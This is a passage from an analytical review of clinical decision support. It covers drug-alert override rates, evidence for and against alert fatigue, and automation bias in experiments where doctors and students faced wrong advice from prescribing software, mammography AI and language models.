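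One study in the review by Poly and colleagues covered three years of warnings at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors there overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. This suggests that doctors wrongly dismissed about 29% of all warnings (40% of 73.3%).

That figure is too high because the two percentages describe different sets of warnings. Poly and colleagues' results for each type show the problem. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the inappropriate share.

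| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly dismissed, per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 2.9 |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 25.9 |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

None of the three types reaches 29%, so no mix of them can. Given the overall override rate of 73.3%, the true figure for the three together must be between about 2% and 17%, depending on how common each type was. The overall share of overrides that were appropriate, 60%, is lower than the share for any of the three types because it also covers other warnings, including those about kidney function, where only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, and those about age, where 26.4% were. The simple average across all six types is 61%, so the reviewers probably examined a similar number of overrides of each type, regardless of how often doctors saw that type.

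The clearest examples of overrides that break no rule involve allergy warnings. AHRQ PSNet (2019) summarises a study of more than 150,000 of these warnings, in which clinicians overrode 81% for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate, so clinicians wrongly overrode about three in every hundred warnings.

Interaction warnings are more worrying, but the estimates for them depend heavily on who judges the overrides. Two research teams that shared several members studied outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises the larger study, which covered 157,483 warnings of all types. According to Poly and colleagues, doctors in that study overrode 60.2% of interaction warnings, and only 12% of those overrides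 were appropriate. In the other study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors overrode 60%, and 68.2% of those overrides were appropriate. The override rates are almost identical, but the first study's figures imply 53 inappropriate overrides per hundred interaction warnings and the second's imply 19.

This gap is harder to explain because *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors and other providers with the highest override rates, so one would expect its result to be worse than average. The two sets of reviewers must have used very different standards or looked at very different samples. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely (Poly and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but this shows only that colleagues can apply the same criteria consistently. Some of the extreme results also come from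 tiny samples. The review's lowest figure for interactions, 0% appropriate, is based on 15 overrides.

Some inappropriate overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 28.5% of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 21.5% at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves. But these studies compare overrides with each other, so they don't show whether patients are safer with the software or without it. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for studies up to the end of 2024 that compared interaction checking with similar care without it, and found only eight.

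### Fatigue or reasoned rejection

One explanation for overridden warnings is fatigue. Doctors get so many warnings that they pay less attention and eventually click through important and trivial ones alike. If so, r, the chance that they follow advice that matches the rule, falls as warnings multiply. The competing explanation is that doctors know most warnings are irrelevant and reject them for good reason. In that case, r stays high and doctors ignore only the irrelevant warnings.

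Fatigue alone would not push rule-following (C) below the unaided baseline (b), because a doctor who ignores every warning prescribes as they would without the software. C falls below b only if the warnings also make the doctor's own prescribing worse, for instance by breaking their concentration. Research on alarms in other settings suggests that false alarms may worsen performance on the task they interrupt, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

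Ancker and colleagues tested two versions of the fatigue explanation in a network of community health centres in and around New York. In the first, overload, clinicians have too much to sort through and too little time. In the second, desensitization, they gradually stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. The records covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners, each of whom typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the reminders, because acceptance of the drug warnings was already too low to fall much further.

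Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding reminders beyond some point reduces the total number accepted. With three reminders, the expected number accepted is proportional to 3 × 0.7³, or 1.03. With five, it is proportional to 5 × 0.7⁵, or 0.84, which is 18% lower. The peak is at about three, and the median clinician was already receiving 3.2 per visit. But the study compared different clinicians and did not randomize the number of reminders. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, but they could not measure time pressure, which may be worse in the clinics where reminders are most frequent.

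Other results fit fatigue less well. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. Those who received more drug warnings per visit accepted reminders almost twice as often, the opposite of what we would expect from overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect some unmeasured difference between patients. There was also no sign of desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and late in the season more patients have probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

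Repetition also lowered acceptance. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats, shown to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. For each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. Ancker and colleagues read this as overload from uninformative messages, but the same pattern would also appear if clinicians had reasons for rejecting the reminders. A doctor who has already decided that a patient should not have a test has little reason to change their mind when the same message returns. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% for those who first accepted it. This difference could reflect clinicians' settled judgments about the patient or their habits.

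Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, tested more directly for fatigue by checking whether the physicians who receive the most warnings override the largest share. Over four days, 461 physicians in a teaching hospital system overrode 93% of 2,455 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The number of warnings a physician received explained only 3% of the variation in override rates, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The average physician saw 1.3 of these warnings a day, which seems too few to cause fatigue.

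The null result is weaker evidence against alert fatigue than it appears. A relationship of that size would be clearly significant across 461 physicians, so the calculation probably used far fewer data points, perhaps groups of physicians. There is also little variation to explain when nearly every physician overrides nearly every alert. Physicians might have become fatigued years earlier, or from messages that Bryant and colleagues did not count.

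Doctors seem to distinguish between warnings. In the 793-bed hospital, override rates ranged from 51.9% for duplicates to 81.9% for allergies. In a 2026 review, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues argue that fatigue is more plausible when doctors override every type of warning at a similar rate. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in one emergency department overrode 57.1% of warnings for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. The difference remained after adjustment for the kind of doctor and other factors. Doctors fatigued by warnings could still pay more attention when a patient is in danger, but they are evidently not overriding them at random.

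The best evidence for fatigue comes from studies that follow doctors over time or look specifically at wrongful overrides. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that override rates rose over 18 months in a hospital that had introduced a new record system. They rose more among doctors who received more warnings, and more among trainees than senior staff. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which doctors received messages asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors in both studies may have been learning which messages to ignore, so neither result separates fatigue from reasoned rejection.

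A chart review of interaction warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner, comes closer to separating fatigue from reasoned rejection. Ancker and colleagues report that experts in that study identified the inappropriate overrides and found only one factor associated with them, the number of non-critical warnings that appeared at the same time. Fatigue would explain this association, but reasoned rejection would not, because an irrelevant warning gives the doctor no reason to reject an important one next to it.

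Doctors may also consider a warning carefully and still be wrong to reject it. Ray and colleagues discuss outpatient data in which interaction warnings had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They suggest that doctors may have underestimated interactions in particular, or that the warnings explained the danger badly. If so, neither closer attention nor fewer warnings would help much. Irrelevant warnings also don't fully explain overrides, since Kenyan officers did not act on many red alerts that experts considered sound.

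Clinicians probably considered and rejected most of the allergy, duplicate and kidney-dose warnings they overrode, because reviewers agreed with nearly all of those overrides. But reviewers judged a large share of the interaction overrides wrong. Fatigue and mistaken judgment could each explain these, and how much each contributes can't be determined from override logs.

### Measuring alert fatigue

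Researchers have made little progress on this question partly because few of them measure fatigue. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of clinical alerts and found only one that gave an operational definition, with explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which assumes that more alerts lead to worse responses. Researchers need to test that assumption. Most of the other reviews reported override or acceptance rates, and only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

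Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other influences on how doctors respond. They have not tested the measure. Its advantage is that it counts a correct override as appropriate, so a doctor who rejects only bad warnings would not count as fatigued.

To apply it, a hospital would first need a baseline from before fatigue set in, such as the first months of a new system. Most hospitals that already have warnings have missed that chance. Reviewers would then have to judge samples of responses against the same written criteria, at the start and repeatedly afterwards. They would need to check accepted warnings as well as overrides, because doctors sometimes accept a warning and then place the same order again. The hospital would also have to allow for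 changes in staff, patients, season and workload.

By the standard sample-size formula, reviewers would need to read about 385 warnings from each period to detect a fall in the share of appropriate responses from 60% to 50%, and about 1,500 from each to detect a fall to 55%. The real numbers would be higher because responses from the same doctor tend to be similar.

The measure is also flawed when most warnings are irrelevant. The Boston doctors who overrode every kidney warning responded appropriately 90.5% of the time. A doctor who had stopped reading the warnings would get the same score, and it would never fall. A hospital could avoid this problem by tracking only the warnings that deserved a change in the order, which amounts to measuring r over time. But if only one warning in eight deserves a change, as in Boston, reviewers must read about 3,100 warnings to find 385 that do.

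Asking doctors whether they feel fatigued is cheaper, but their answers are hard to interpret. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. A survey could therefore find low fatigue at a hospital whose warnings achieve very little.

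### Fewer warnings and better targets

The obvious remedy is to remove warnings that don't apply to the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* looked at 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions in a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2%. Some false alarms arose because the software compared drugs over too long a period, so it could flag two drugs a patient wasn't taking at the same time. Others arose because it ignored test results such as the QTc value, a measurement from a heart tracing that shows whether a patient is at risk from drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm.

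Warnings about combining two kinds of blood thinner made up 49.8% of the total. Switching them off would be a mistake, even though it would halve the number of warnings, because a patient who takes both drugs together can bleed dangerously. If many of these warnings concern patients changing from one drug to the other, a shorter comparison period would remove those warnings and keep the rest.

Any filter will also remove some important warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors heed 40 of every 100 important warnings, and a new filter removes 10 important ones along with thousands of irrelevant ones. Doctors must then heed more than 44% of the remaining 90 to act on more important warnings than before. That seems achievable if fatigue caused the overrides. But if doctors misjudged the danger, the filter may only make things worse, and Ray and colleagues suggest that stating the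 severity more clearly would work better.

A fall in the override rate does not prove that filtering warnings has worked. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' overrides fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant warnings. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 warnings and the hospital deletes 500 that they always overrode, they now override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. The whole fall could therefore come from the deletion, even if pharmacists respond to the remaining warnings just as they did before. The deletion would still save time, but to show that it reduces wrongful overrides, the hospital would have to count how many important warnings people heed before and after. Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeated warnings for the same patient. This is easier than judging the relevance of each warning and seems less risky, provided the patient's condition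 has not changed.

Timing and prominence matter to doctors as well. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the chart for another purpose. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* accepted false alarms and interruptions when the danger was serious. Many hospitals already grade warnings by severity for this reason. But when Hussain and colleagues compared designs across 22 studies, neither grading nor shortcuts for correcting the order appeared to raise acceptance. Kwan and colleagues found larger gains where doctors could act within the tool, so the evidence on shortcuts is mixed.

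Sending the warning to someone else was the only change that appeared to help. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice delivered as pop-ups and 61.57% of the advice delivered in other ways. In four of the seven studies of alternatives, the software alerted a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. Two used fax or mail, and in the seventh the doctor chose when to run the check. Hussain and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist's advice is more polite than a pop-up in red capitals, that doctors are used to consulting pharmacists about drugs, and that pharmacists pass on only what is relevant.

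The evidence for the last explanation is fairly good. When pharmacists in the teaching hospital reviewed prescribers' overrides of very severe warnings, they thought advice was needed in only 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of that advice. But the comparison by Hussain and colleagues rests on few studies, which covered different drugs in different hospitals. The studies measured whether prescribers took the advice, not whether it was right. They also left out hard stops, which are warnings that a doctor cannot easily override.

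Pharmacists may not always be the best people to receive drug warnings. In the New York health centres, nurse practitioners accepted warnings more than four times as often as physicians after adjusting for their patients' illnesses, though both groups accepted fewer than 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so may learn more from a warning. A hospital could use such differences to decide who sees which warnings, but it would first need to know whether the extra acceptances were correct.

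Moving warnings to pharmacists can also move the burden of reading the irrelevant ones. The pharmacists who overrode 86% of their warnings after the clean-up were not obviously less burdened than doctors. Zhao, Schneider and Decker (2026), in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, studied the warnings that pharmacists override when dispensing drugs to outpatients, and recommend refining those warnings to reduce fatigue among pharmacists too.

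## Following wrong advice

Wrong advice is the most direct way for decision support to make people follow rules worse than they would without it. A doctor who trusts the software when it is wrong can make an omission error, skipping a check they would otherwise have made because the software gave no warning, or a commission error, acting on a false alarm.

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier developed these ideas in the 1990s, partly through flight simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises findings from aviation and similar work that people overlooked problems an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes an explanation from Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard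 about the information they have.

### Planted errors in a prescribing system

Lyell and colleagues tested both kinds of error in their experiment with simulated patients. The medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, prescribed from lists of three or eight drugs, one of which was dangerous for the patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The students could at any time open a standard drug reference with the information they needed to catch every error. The researchers told them that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

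In the table, incorrect support means the software both missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students knew when the software was switched off.

| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Both errors, per 100 scenarios | 56.5 | 13.6 | 142.1 |

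Correct warnings prevented most of the errors students made on their own. But when the software failed, the students did far worse than they had without it. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference to either kind of automation error.

The students obeyed false alarms much more readily than practising doctors seem to, given that clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction warnings. The students had little experience of prescribing, and the researchers had vouched for the software. Doctors who see false alarms every day have learned to dismiss them, so the 64.3% figure is probably a poor guide to how often they would obey one in a working hospital. The figure for missed errors may apply better to them, because they get almost no practice at suspecting an error when no warning appears.

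### How often the software must be right

The table also shows how reliable the software would have to be for these students to benefit from it. Let p be the share of scenarios in which the software is right. With support, students miss the dangerous drug in 8.3p + 77.8(1 − p) per cent of scenarios. Setting this equal to the unaided 49.1% gives

p = (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) = 0.41.

The software would therefore reduce omissions if it was right in more than about 41% of scenarios. The same calculation for both errors added together gives

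p = (142.1 − 56.5) / (142.1 − 13.6) = 0.67.

The second figure is higher because warnings barely reduce how often students withhold safe drugs, while false alarms greatly increase it. If withholding safe drugs were the only error counted, the software would have to be right in about 96% of scenarios to break even. Adding the two kinds of error together treats them as equally bad. If missing a dangerous drug counted five times as much as withholding a safe one, the break-even point would be 49%.

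These thresholds are low because the students did so badly on their own. If experienced doctors missed only 20% of the dangerous drugs unaided (a hypothetical figure) but behaved like the students when they had support, the software would have to be right in 83% of scenarios just to avoid increasing omissions.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way however reliable the software is, and they may not. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on highly accurate automation and so were less likely to notice when it failed. In their own experiment, the software was wrong in half of the supported scenarios. People might trust a system much more after months of correct advice than after a researcher's assurance.

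Following wrong advice has a limited effect on average performance. If the students had missed every dangerous drug that the software missed and obeyed every false alarm, but still made their usual few mistakes when it was right, the break-even points would have risen from 41% to 56% for omissions and from 67% to 77% for both errors. Even total reliance would not make a 95% accurate system harmful on average for operators as weak as these students, though it would make the remaining failures harder to catch.

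The unaided baseline could also shift. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before they began using AI routinely, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomized, so different patients or seasonal variation could explain some of the fall. But if the endoscopists did lose some skill, a hospital that measured its baseline after introducing the software would set that baseline too low and overestimate the software's benefit.

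### Less checking

The system recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to examine why students missed so much, leaving out the scenarios with interruptions. Without support, students looked up the dangerous drug 47.1% of the time. With correct support, they looked it up about as often (44.2%), probably because the warning drew attention to the drug and offered a link. When the support gave no warning, they looked it up only 15.4% of the time.

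Students who looked up the drug were more likely to catch the error, but many still missed it:

| | Share who looked up the dangerous drug | Missed the error after looking it up | Missed the error without looking it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Incorrect support | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

These figures suggest that skipped checks caused roughly two fifths of the increase in missed errors over the unaided rate. If students with incorrect support had looked up the drug 47.1% of the time and had otherwise performed as they did, they would have missed about 65% of the errors instead of 77%. This estimate of the effect of skipped checks is probably too high, because the students who looked things up may have been more careful in general.

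The rest of the increase must have another source. Among students who never opened the page, those without software caught 42.5% of the errors, presumably from memory, while those with incorrect support caught 17.2%. Students with software seem to have stopped using what they already knew. Even students who opened the right page did worse with incorrect support. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, the published report of this analysis, connects this to "looking but not seeing", in which people have the relevant information in front of them but don't process it. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them, so their problem was not the overload that is supposed to cause alert fatigue.

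### Silence and practising clinicians

Experienced clinicians also miss more when the AI they are using misses something. Sánchez describes a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

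One possible remedy is to have the software state openly that it is giving no opinion. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. Each cause has a standard treatment, so a correct decision in this experiment is close to following a guideline. Every clinician began with three cases without AI. In the next six, some saw all the AI's predictions, including wrong ones, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. The table covers the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to make the system more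 realistic.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to give a needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave an unneeded treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the overtreatment but none of the undertreatment. Clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but they may still have read it as a "no". The remaining predictions may also have drawn their attention to other causes. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness could explain part of the difference. In an exploratory comparison, undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced users also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

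### Wrong recommendations

The best-known evidence on commission errors by experts is from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose results Sánchez reports, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A fictitious AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to make it seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

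The drop is large, but it overstates the harm from wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the radiologists were without one. They would have rated some images incorrectly on their own, and part of the gap reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. The problem is also not unique to AI. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

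Language models raise a further concern because they can give wrong advice in fluent, confident prose. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested how such advice affects physicians in a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

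Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the difference there was about 28 points. As with the mammograms, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done with no advice.

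In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI's help and 62.3% without it. One of the investigators works for the company that makes the system. The unaided doctors also had no reference material, which probably made the gain look larger.

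When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it. The diagnosis also matched in 38.8% of the unaided consultations, where the AI ran in the background and doctors could not see its suggestion. Difficult cases mislead doctors and machines in similar ways. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of the AI's influence, and it could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

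### Effort and the habit of accepting

People may also accept wrong advice because rejecting it is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 American crowd workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, which they believed an AI had extracted, against tables from company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

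The extra effort of entering a correction made workers reject fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as an example of how mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for workers who didn't have to enter a correction). Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. With a more accurate AI, accepting more figures would look even better for average accuracy, though each wrong figure would still be more likely to get through.

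The kind of error mattered far more than the effort. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. This result rests on very few tables, but it is a bad sign for rule-following. Reviewers can spot a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to spot a broken rule they have to apply the rule themselves, which is the work the advice was meant to save.

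Workers with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptics did. Fewer than half of the workers answered the questions about their attitudes, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so a company cannot assume that teaching scepticism would help workers catch more errors.

### Training, explanations and deciding first

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had little success. These included training people about it, exposing them to the machine's failures and prompting them to check. Their own instruction to check the reference every time did not prevent the errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a small bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Making the first three suggestions wrong did not help either, perhaps because many workers did not notice.

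In the trial of trained physicians, participants were still open to serious errors after 20 hours of training in AI. The trial doesn't prove that such training is useless, as is sometimes claimed, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The same team got a better result by giving physicians a signal about each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, all of whom could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced each rating by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. The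 group that saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the traffic light gives the physician a second machine opinion as well as a reminder to think. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into sound advice, but they may be much worse at spotting mistakes that language models tend to share. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then make physicians rely on it more. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

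Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its advice, on the theory that a doctor who sees its reasoning can find the flaw in it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomized 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| Output from GPT-4 | Change in accuracy compared with no AI, in points | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
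|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. The benefit more likely came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning may also have accepted correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. In the notation of the first section, the reasoning seems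 to have raised q and perhaps r without lowering w. The list of five diagnoses did much worse on w, although it resembles how doctors normally work through a case. Each format produced only a handful of wrong diagnoses, not always on the same cases, so these comparisons are rough.

Other research on explanations is also mixed. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made users think for longer when they disagreed with a model, which might reduce over-reliance. It also cites earlier work in which explanations made users too confident in the model and less able to spot a serious error.

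Deciding first and consulting the machine afterwards seems more promising in theory, particularly for preventing omissions. A doctor who has already checked an order can't skip the check because no warning appeared. Clinicians who have made up their minds also seem fairly resistant to bad advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a column on patient safety, cites a review in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. The figure was 20% in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

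However, people also hold on to their mistakes. In those same datasets, people who started out wrong accepted correct advice only 34% of the time. Deciding first could therefore lower r as well as w, and the loss could be larger than the gain if the machine is accurate. Deciding first also takes up time the software was supposed to save.

Settling this would require a trial that randomized whether people decided before or after seeing the advice. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsider after seeing advice from GPT-4. The researchers scored the answers against clinical guidelines, so the study comes close to measuring rule-following. But all of the physicians decided first, so the study can't show whether they did better than they would have if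 they had seen the advice from the start. Sánchez recommends that medical schools teach the habit of deciding first, and notes that nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnosis.

### Are the experiments realistic?

The systems in these experiments were wrong much more often than most systems in clinical use. Their advice was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms and in half of the scenarios where the medical students received decision support. Sánchez objects that such studies show that people are susceptible to wrong advice but don't give a realistic estimate of the harm.

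This is right about the total harm, which depends on how often the machine fails. Judging by the students' results, if the prescribing software had missed one dangerous drug in 20, they would have missed about 12% of dangerous drugs, compared with 49% unaided. About a third of the 12% would have come from the software's failures. This improvement is consistent with the gains in clinical trials of reminders, where the advice was nearly always right.

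The objection is weaker for w, the chance that people follow wrong advice. An experiment with frequent errors could underestimate w, since participants have more chances to notice that the machine is unreliable. Other features of the experiments push the estimate up. Nobody suffers if a participant gets a simulated case wrong, and many participants know little about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies with evidence of automation bias used crowd workers with no stake in the result. When experts did tasks from their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. The radiologists and hospital clinicians described above are exceptions, although they too were working on test cases.

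There is less evidence from real care, and it is less alarming. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The students followed false alarms far more often, but a quarter is still a lot of patients to expose to a risk of bleeding. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which specialists' notes looked the same whether or not a chatbot had assessed the patient first. The specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot's text, but the trial did not examine what they did when it was wrong.

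The most reassuring evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. If radiologists had become careless about cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds in the AI group. Slightly fewer did, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. Radiologists may well have missed some cancers because of the AI, but the system was accurate enough that the gains made up for them.

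Hospitals do not always have a system this accurate. Hundreds of them in the United States used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The medical students' software would have had to be right 41% of the time to reduce omissions, and the sepsis model caught a smaller share of cases than that. The tasks are too different to apply that threshold directly, but error rates like those in the experiments do occur in practice. Clinicians who used the model would have had difficulty noticing these errors, since they saw its alerts one patient at a time and got no alert for most of the cases it missed.

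## Required reasons, hard stops and binding orders

A doctor can refuse most of the advice described so far with a click. Hospitals and regulators that want more obedience can make refusing harder or riskier. The mildest way is to require a written reason, which takes the operator a little time and leaves a record that colleagues, managers or a court may read. A hard stop is stricter, because the software blocks the order. Some hard stops let the operator continue after a significant extra step, such as a call to a pharmacist or specialist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. The operator then loses more time and may need someone else's agreement. The strictest measure is an order that the law obliges the operator to obey, such as a cockpit instruction to climb. A pilot can refuse it with no effort by carrying on as before, but this can lead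 to an investigation or a penalty.

Making advice harder to refuse discourages people from refusing good advice as well as bad, so it raises both w and r in the notation of the first section. If refusal were impossible, both would be 1 and C would equal q, meaning that people would keep the rule exactly as often as the machine's advice matched it.

### Reasons that other people can read

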